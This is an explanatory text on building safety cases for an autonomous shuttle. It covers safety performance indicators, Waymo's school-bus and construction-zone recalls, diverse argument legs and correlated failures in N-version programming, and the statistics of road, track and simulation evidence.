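Even a well-tested assumption can become false later. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect this. Each SPI is tied to a claim or assumption in the safety case and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim or assumption is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. A metric such as the fleet's average speed is an SPI only if something in the case depends on it.

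Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count more frequent events, such as near misses, that tend to come before those outcomes. Someone has to show that a leading indicator is related to harm.

The European Commission presented a study of this question in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it tested indicators on SHRP2, an American collection of driving data that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The study scored each indicator by its area under the curve, which is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883. Time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed, scored 0.832.

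These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that either indicator would still produce many false alarms. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of the driving that leads to a crash and 20% of normal driving, and one stretch of driving in 100,000 leads to a crash. It would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every one it flags that leads to a crash. An operator could still use it to see whether the whole fleet is getting worse from month to month, but not to pick out individual trips that nearly ended in a crash.

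The SHRP2 data also come from human drivers. A driverless vehicle may keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still fail to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Headway would be a poor indicator of the shuttle's main hazard, so the operator also needs SPIs like those in the last row of the table, written for the assumptions in its own safety case.

### When the place no longer matches the ODD

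Fog can put the shuttle outside its ODD, but a street can also change while still fitting the ODD's description. If a supermarket opens on a quiet street, the shuttle will meet far more people there, many of them pushing trolleys, even though the street is still on the map and the weather is still dry.

The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues addresses the fog example by splitting the top of the argument into two claims. One covers safety within the defined operating context, and the other covers safety outside it, including unplanned excursions and planned periods when a person takes control. The guidance is less helpful with the supermarket example because it covers only work done before the vehicle enters service. For that example, the operator needs to count encounters street by street.

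Sometimes the ODD is too broad. In 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled its vehicles because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the vehicles could drive in bad weather and updated their maps, according to NHTSA (2026). A company can narrow the ODD in this way quickly, without first understanding the software fault.

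### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how some of its cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The software included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features did not cause the problem until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on.

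Waymo does not state in the report what it had assumed. It may have assumed that the new prediction method would not change how the cars behaved around stopped buses. Or its engineers may have considered whether it would, tested it and missed the problem. Nothing in the report shows which happened.

Waymo identified the first known event, on 22 September 2025, through field monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms, a rate that a good SPI would measure. The American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that month after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations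 and no collisions. Waymo mentions no limits on driving near school buses in the meantime, although such limits might have prevented some violations.

The fix was meant to stop the cars from prioritising getting out of the way, but a car can pass a school bus for other reasons. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human behaviour would have been a poor benchmark in this case.

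Whatever the cause turns out to be, the software let a human assistant's wrong answer override a correct decision to stop. The shuttle's operator could avoid relying on the assistant by keeping the shuttle stationary whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. The shuttle would then occasionally get stuck behind a bus with a broken arm.

The NTSB is also investigating an event in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November the US road safety agency opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete. The Austin school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools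 have recorded six.

Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and citations miss some events, including the first one in September 2025. A much better SPI would be the number of times Waymo's cars pass an extended stop arm per thousand encounters with a stopped bus.

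### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, passing signs that marked closed ramps. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the construction was planned in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

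On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

Waymo again does not state what it had assumed. It may have expected its maps to include planned closures, or its cars to recognise cones and signs without help from the maps, but nothing in the report favours either explanation. In June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned zones and let remote staff give more help if a car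 enters one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The restrictions were quick and sensible, but deciding when to lift them was harder. The measures taken after the Phoenix events addressed closures, and a month later cars entered construction zones in a different way. Before lifting a restriction, an operator should record as a new assumption that the cause it fixed was the only important one, and choose a safety performance indicator (SPI) that would show if that assumption was wrong.

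## Why diverse evidence adds confidence

Some of the shuttle operator's assumptions may turn out to be false, however carefully it records and checks them. The operator can prepare for this by supporting an important claim with two argument legs, which are separate lines of argument and evidence. If a false assumption undermines one leg, the other may still hold. But two legs help less when a single cause can defeat both, as with the shuttle's two braking channels.

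*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary arguments, in which each premise covers part of the claim, from alternative arguments, in which each premise supports the claim by itself. The shuttle's claims about detection and braking are complementary rather than separate legs, because the shuttle needs both to stop in time. If the operator has a 5% doubt about each, its doubt about stopping could be as high as 10%. Alternative arguments are separate legs, and together they can leave less doubt than either leg alone.

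### Two checks on one detector

Suppose an assessor thinks the shuttle's pedestrian detector is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. A safe detector passes a certain check with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. Under Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

1 × 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The odds are now 9 to 1 that the detector is safe, a probability of 90%. If it also passes a second, equally good check, the odds become 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

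The second multiplication is correct only if the checks are conditionally independent. This means, among unsafe detectors, those that pass the first check are no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and the same is true of safe detectors. The results can still agree most of the time, because safe detectors tend to pass both checks.

If the second check repeats the first, for example by running the same recordings through the same software, every detector that passed once will pass again. Safe and unsafe detectors that passed the first check are equally sure to pass the second, so the second result multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 9 to 1.

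Most pairs of checks fall in between. If half of the unsafe detectors that pass the first check also pass the second, while safe ones still pass with probability 0.9, the second pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, bringing them to about 16 to 1. The value of a second check depends mainly on how well it catches the unsafe detectors that the first one missed, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

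### When two legs share an assumption

A leg is unsound if something is wrong with it that stops it from supporting the claim. Suppose each of two legs is unsound with probability 5%. If they go wrong independently, both are unsound with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that 2 of each leg's 5 percentage points come from one common assumption, for example that pedestrians behave as they did in last year's recordings. If this assumption is false, both legs are unsound. If it is true, each leg can still fail for reasons of its own, with a probability x that has to bring its total to 5%:

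0.02 + 0.98x = 0.05, so x = 0.03/0.98 ≈ 0.0306.

If these separate reasons are independent, the probability that both legs are unsound is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.0209, or about 2.1%.

The 2.1% is more than eight times the figure for independent legs, although neither leg has become weaker. Nearly all of it comes from the common assumption. A third leg that relied on the same assumption would reduce it only to 2.0%, whereas halving the doubt about the assumption would reduce it to about 1.1%. An operator in this position should spend its money on checking the assumption.

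### Research on two-legged arguments

Engineers used multi-legged arguments for years without a formal theory of them. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, used two legs to support a claim about how often the software in its primary protection system would fail when needed. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) made a tentative start on a theory.

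Doubt about a claim can come from the evidence or from the assumptions behind it. In one example, a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row. This justifies 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the doubt about the evidence but not the doubt about the assumption.

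Their next example has larger doubts. The evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false, in which case Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false too. The total doubt with one leg is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 19%, so confidence is 81%. They then add a second leg of the same strength, and cautiously assume that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. The benefit depends on how often both legs' assumptions are false together:

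| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |

The gain can be larger when the legs are of different kinds. If the second leg is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the test leg raises confidence to 98.1% if the assumptions are independent.

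Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that they would be. If the operator found that its tests didn't resemble real traffic, it should also suspect that it had misunderstood the traffic when it wrote the specification. They cite research showing that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, even though they check each other's measurements in many different ways.

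The proof and test legs can also contradict each other. If the proof is supposed to show that the software has no faults, a single failure in testing refutes it. The test leg may still support its claim, because one failure alongside 6,635 successes justifies 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of an argument with a test leg and a proof leg. The model includes doubt about the specification and about the oracle, which is the program or person that decides whether each test result is correct. In one example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. When Littlewood and Wright made errors in the specification and the oracle more likely to occur together, the second leg helped less.

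### When good results lower confidence

A perfect test result can come from a fault in the test. Suppose earlier tests showed that the shuttle's detector misses about 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and it then detects all 10,000 in a new series. The chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 22,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the logging software records every run as a success, a logging fault is about 22 times more likely than luck to explain the result. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses this effect with examples from archaeology, law and cryptography, where unanimous evidence can reduce confidence once people allow for a systemic failure.

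Littlewood and Wright found that a whole argument leg can have this effect. In one example, an expert begins with 80% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. But if the expert has both, confidence is only 96.7%. Adding the proof to the tests makes the doubt nearly ninety times larger, even though each leg raises confidence on its own.

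This happens because a proof can also succeed for two reasons: the program is perfect, or the specification is wrong. The expert gives the program less than a 1% chance of being perfect, and an imperfect program almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes against an incorrect specification. A successful proof is therefore over 100 times more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is correct, and it raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to almost 4%. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which in this model never reports a failure, so the tests lose most of their value.

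Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search and acknowledge that some of its figures may be unrealistic. They don't say how often the effect occurs in practice, and an operator would be silly to leave out a proof for fear of it. But when a difficult check succeeds too easily, engineers should inspect the specification and the test equipment before they count the result as evidence.

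The example is also a reason to be cautious about software that combines evidence automatically. Such tools often use Bayesian networks, which Queen Mary University of London's *Safety Arguments* recommends as the best and most mature way to combine diverse, uncertain evidence numerically. Littlewood and Wright used a network with only six variables, and its results still surprised them. They understood the results only because they had worked out the formulas as well as the numbers.

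Philosophers have studied the more general idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that this can fail even when the sources of evidence are probably reliable. The following example applies their formulas to invented figures. An attempted proof that a program always obeys the brake command is valid for half of the programs that do and for none of those that don't. A checker is competent with probability 0.8, and an incompetent one approves half of all proofs, whether or not they are valid. Starting from even odds, two independent checkers who approve the same proof raise the odds that the program always obeys to 41 to 1. If they each approve a different proof, the odds rise to only 25 to 1. Checking the same proof twice helps more here because one valid proof is enough to settle the question.

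The 2020 paper *Variety of Evidence* is more favourable to the idea that diverse evidence adds confidence, which holds in many of its models but not all. Diversity is a good rule of thumb with exceptions, so a safety case should explain what its second leg adds.

### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known experiment on whether separately made things fail independently concerns software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely be wrong at the same time.

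In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on one million random inputs, where its outputs were checked against those of another, heavily tested program.

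Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

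The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson had already used experience from an earlier experiment to remove ambiguities from the specification, and they attribute neither mistake to the specification.

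Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion applied only to one small program, and it meant that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 admitted programs, written in three languages with five coding tools, had 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% of pairs written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs written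 with different tools.

Voting still reduced failures, so diversity can be worth having even when the versions are far from independent. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times.

### From programs to arguments

The experiments show that people who work separately can make the same mistake because the same part of the problem is hard. This also applies to safety arguments. If everyone finds it hard to imagine how a child on a scooter behaves, two teams who never meet may both leave children on scooters out of their tests. The legs of a real safety case may be even less independent than the students' programs, since the people who write them often work for the same company and share documents.

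The numbers measured on the 27 programs don't apply directly to safety cases, because those programs all did the same job from one specification. A proof and a road test are hard to get right in different places, so their errors may overlap less. We also can't run an argument a million times and count how often it is wrong. Even for software, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between versions at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

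The comparison also fails because two legs don't always give more confidence than the better one, as Littlewood and Wright's example shows. By contrast, a protection system that works whenever either of its two channels works is at least as reliable as the better channel. The experiments are therefore good evidence against assuming that legs are independent, but they can't show how dependent a particular pair is.

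### Testing whether legs are diverse

Knight and Leveson warn against relying on chance to produce diversity. They point out that hardware designers look for causes that could make several parts fail together, and change the design to remove those causes. The writers of a safety case can do the same for the legs of its argument.

Take the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians at 25 metres. One leg consists of track tests with moving dummies and the other of recorded drives on real streets. They look different, but they could share a weakness in any of these respects:

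| What should differ | How the two legs could share a weakness |
|---|---|
| Method | Both count detections in a sample of situations, so neither covers a situation missing from both samples |
| Data | Engineers chose the track scenarios from the same recorded drives |
| People | One engineer decides in both legs what counts as a detection |
| Tools | Both use a logger whose position readings are 0.2 seconds old, which adds 2.2 metres to every detection distance at 40 km/h |
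| Assumptions | Both assume clean sensors, because staff clean them before each session |
| Ways of being wrong | The detector relies on movement, and almost everyone in both legs is walking |

*The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, sorts methods of argument into three kinds. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules, as a proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics, and a qualitative one relies on factors such as staff skills and compliance with standards. The paper recommends keeping these kinds of argument separate. A reviewer can then see whether two legs use different reasoning.

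The test for people and tools also applies to AI. If the operator asks three AI agents to review its list of hazards and all three find it complete, their agreement may count for little more than one review. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model family, a document source or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

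The last row of the table matters most, because legs can differ in the other five respects and still fail together, just as programs produced by different coding tools failed on the same inputs. Conversely, two legs can safely share a logger if someone has checked it against a tape measure. Claveau and Grenier likewise call two items of evidence varied when most of the reasons one might be unreliable don't apply to the other.

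To use this test, the author of each leg describes how that leg could produce a good result for an unsafe shuttle. Someone else then checks whether the other leg would reveal the problem. It would not reveal a detector that relies on movement, so the operator should add recordings of people waiting at kerbs and tests with dummies that stand still.

The operator can also measure how often the two kinds of test miss the same faults by deliberately introducing faults into the detector. Suppose engineers make 20 faulty versions, for example by retraining the detector without pictures of people in dark clothes. The track tests miss 4 of them and the recorded drives miss 5. If the two kinds of test were independent, about 1 version would escape both, and all 4 versions that escape the track tests would also escape the recorded drives only about once in 1,000 times. If all 4 do escape both, the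 recorded drives add much less confidence than they appear to. Finding few shared misses proves less than finding many, because engineers can introduce only the faults they think of.

Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that engineers might deliberately choose assumptions that are unlikely to be false together. They expect, however, that each leg would then have to assume less and so would need more evidence. For the shuttle, a leg that doesn't assume clean sensors needs tests at several levels of dirt.

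### Can diversity excuse weak legs?

If the doubts left by separate arguments can be multiplied together, a manufacturer could reach high confidence by piling up poor arguments. Nobody would accept an argument that gives only 60% confidence, but four of them would leave a doubt of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, for a combined confidence of more than 97%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts of diverse legs. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. But they draw the conclusion only if assessors have judged both legs sound, so a reader who dislikes one leg can't simply use the other. The case must also include a side claim, with its own support, that the legs are diverse enough. If the four weak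 legs above all had the same gap, their combined confidence would be only 60%. Weak legs often share a gap, such as a shortage of pictures taken at night.

However, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the side claim too pessimistically. They multiply 99.5% by the assessor's 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. If the legs turned out not to be diverse, the operator would still have the tests, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

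Bloomfield and Littlewood's earlier figures also answer the objection. One leg with a 10% doubt about its evidence and 10% about its assumptions left a total doubt of 19%. Adding a second such leg with independent assumptions reduces this to 10.9%. Keeping one leg and roughly doubling its tests gives the same total, because it cuts the doubt about the evidence to 1%. Two weak legs are no better than one strong leg in this model, while two strong legs leave a doubt of only 2%. A good case needs both better evidence and different assumptions because they reduce different kinds of doubt.

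The objection is right about cases that rely only on the number of legs. An assessor can guard against this by setting aside the strongest leg and reading the rest. If the rest would persuade nobody, the assessor should judge the case as having one leg.

A small second leg of evidence can be worthwhile if it targets a known weakness in the first. For example, if the recorded drives depend on labels that mark where each pedestrian stood, surveyors could measure the true positions of 50 people and compare them with the labels. These measurements would prove very little about the detector, but they could expose a labelling error that affects thousands of hours of recordings.

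## What tests, simulation, analysis and road data can each show

The shuttle operator's target is at most one failure to brake for a crossing pedestrian in 100 million hours. Driving without any such failure would be the most direct evidence, but it would take so many hours that the operator also needs other kinds of evidence.

### Driving without a failure

If the shuttles fail at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that they drive n hours without a failure is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. An operator that has seen no failures in n hours can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 3/n. To claim a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, the operator needs about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day would take 82 years to drive that many hours. If one failure happened in that time, the operator would need a total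 of about 474 million hours to make the same claim.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than claimed, such a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The 95% isn't the probability that the shuttle meets its target, which also depends on what engineers knew before the driving began. The calculation assumes that the software and the streets stay the same throughout.

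In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to American roads. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

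The mileage is now within reach. *Safety Impact*, Waymo's own data page, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But Waymo drove them after release, with software that kept changing, and the page combines deaths with serious injuries. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, the total is also only 18 million hours, or 6% of what the shuttle would need.

### Crash records from service

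Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. It can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get no appreciable snow.

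Researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the 82% on Waymo's own page. They had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Other companies don't publish their mileage,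 so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

Both analyses have the weakness of relying on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that operators write themselves. Insurance claims are a useful check on those reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring driverless cars, cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

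Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found several ways the federal crash reports can mislead. One is that about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, so no one inside could be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. That share is a benefit to public safety but not evidence of better driving. The pedestrian figures largely avoid this problem because the person at risk is outside the car.

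Jang also used a language model to sort the written crash reports. Of 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way. Its output tended to follow the operator's account, even when it was instructed to use only the contact points. An assessor who uses AI to read such reports should check a sample against the physical evidence.

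This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver would on the same streets. But that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Regulation No. 185 calls for a comparison with a competent and careful driver. Waymo models an attentive, sober driver to study individual conflicts, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo says the crash data don't establish whether its cars are "safe enough" and leaves that question to its safety case.

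Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses while their crash record was excellent. The shuttle drove none of these miles, and it has different sensors and software.

### Using what engineers already know

The rule of 3/n leaves out everything that engineers learned before the driving began. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally need a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

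When there have been no failures, the least favourable distribution has only two possible rates. If the system meets its goal, its rate is exactly the goal, ε. If it doesn't, its rate is just above p, the highest rate the assessor is willing to accept, because a worse system would be easier to expose. With initial confidence θ, the odds that the rate is at most p after n failure-free hours or miles are

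θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the same question as Kalra and Paddock, with the engineering goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

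If the shuttle's engineering goal is 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour and the assessor is 90% confident that the design meets it, the required hours fall from 300 million to about 75 million. The fleet would still need 21 years to accumulate them.

The initial confidence must come from evidence other than driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, which is more convincing than general faith in the company. No amount of driving can support a claim that the system is better than its engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that goal.

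The method also requires far more miles if a failure occurs. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% initial confidence would need about 190 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death would raise the requirement to 3.9 billion miles.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs showing when software was wrong, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they are used in a deliberately cautious way. The shuttle's log should therefore distinguish between braking when nobody is there and failing to brake for a person.

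If a shuttle brakes for a pedestrian and no collision occurs, it can be hard to establish whether the braking prevented one. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of how the pedestrian would have moved.

### Track tests and road tests

Ordinary driving is an inefficient way to test how the shuttle handles pedestrians, because one enters its path only once every 100 hours. On a track, engineers can stage an encounter every few minutes. The target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour allows one failure in a million encounters, so demonstrating it directly would take 3 million staged encounters without a failure.

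Testing the channels separately takes far fewer encounters than testing them together. The main channel may miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, which takes 30,000 encounters without a miss to support. The backup may fail 1 time in 100, which takes 300 without a failure. But the target depends on how often the two fail together, which separate tests can't show.

Track tests are best for measuring physical quantities, such as how far the real shuttle travels on a wet surface before stopping and how far away its sensors first detect a dummy. Engineers can repeat a test exactly and change one condition at a time. Track tests don't show the effects of anything that differs between the track and the street, including the differences between dummies and real pedestrians.

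Road tests with a safety driver expose the shuttle to real people and to situations that nobody thought to stage, and they show how often each situation occurs. But 10,000 hours of road tests would include only about 100 encounters. Even with no misses, these would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 3%, which is 300 times the main channel's limit.

Developers sometimes point to a fall in takeovers by safety drivers. Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating this trend to make safety claims, though it can help with planning. Takeovers may fall because the software has improved or because the drivers have become more relaxed.

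### When to believe a simulator

A simulator can run a million crossings without endangering anyone, but those runs are evidence about the simulated shuttle, so the operator has to show that the real one would behave the same way.

The European guidance edited by Ciuffo and colleagues divides this work into managing the simulation, describing it, verifying it, validating it and assessing its credibility. For the shuttle, the work might look like this:

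- Management: named engineers maintain the models and record which version produced each result.
- Description: they state what the simulator is for and what it leaves out, such as spray from other vehicles.
- Verification: they check that the program solves its own equations correctly, for example by comparing a simulated stop with a calculation by hand.
- Validation: they repeat track tests in the simulator and compare the results, using tests that they did not use to tune it.
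- Credibility assessment: someone judges whether the remaining differences are small enough for the claim that the simulation supports.

A simulator can be accurate enough to support one claim but not another. Suppose that in rain the simulated shuttle detects a dummy up to 3 metres farther away than the real shuttle does, and that the shuttle's margin on a wet road is only 4 metres. A simulated stop with 2 metres to spare might be a collision in reality, so the operator should subtract 3 metres from every simulated detection distance in rain. The same error would hardly matter in a simulation of how smoothly the shuttle pulls away from a stop.

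The comparison also covers only conditions that engineers can reproduce on the track. If they never tested at dusk with a low sun, they don't know how large the simulator's error is in those conditions.

Simulated and staged scenarios may also begin in a situation that the automated vehicle would have avoided by acting earlier, as Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren point out in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*. A test might start with the shuttle passing a bus stop at 40 km/h, although in service it would already have slowed down for the waiting passengers. The result would be accurate but irrelevant. Starting the test at 20 km/h would be a worse mistake if the real shuttle doesn't slow down, because the test would be far too easy.

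### What a coverage figure means

Nobody can test every scenario, so the operator has to show that the tested scenarios represent the rest well enough. Regulation No. 185 requires this for virtual, track and road tests combined. Foretellix quotes an annex under which a manufacturer can measure coverage by both the scenarios tested and the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them. Researchers also use "coverage" in other ways, such as for the share of critical scenarios that a search has found.

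The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each condition into categories and count the combinations. Suppose the operator describes a crossing by four walking speeds, three angles, three levels of light, and dry or wet weather. This gives 72 combinations, and if the operator tests them all, coverage is 100%. A reviewer then points out that every dummy was an adult in light clothing. If the description also includes light and dark clothing, and adults, children and people on scooters, there are 432 combinations, and the same 72 tests cover 17% of them.

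A coverage figure measures only how much of a list of conditions the tests have explored. Changing the list can change the figure even when the tests and the vehicle stay the same, so a reviewer should read the list before looking at the percentage.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, derive acceptance criteria from a measure of how much of real traffic the tests cover. They describe a scenario by quantities such as a road user's speed and position, and use recorded traffic to estimate how common each value is. They divide each quantity's range into sections and choose one test value to represent each section. A test's contribution to coverage is the probability that real traffic falls within the sections it represents, so common situations count for more than rare ones.

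Their first criterion is a minimum coverage, for example 99.73%, the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of its centre. A manufacturer could reach any coverage by letting one test represent a very wide range of situations, so the second criterion limits the variance within each section, which measures how much the real situations differ from the test that represents them.

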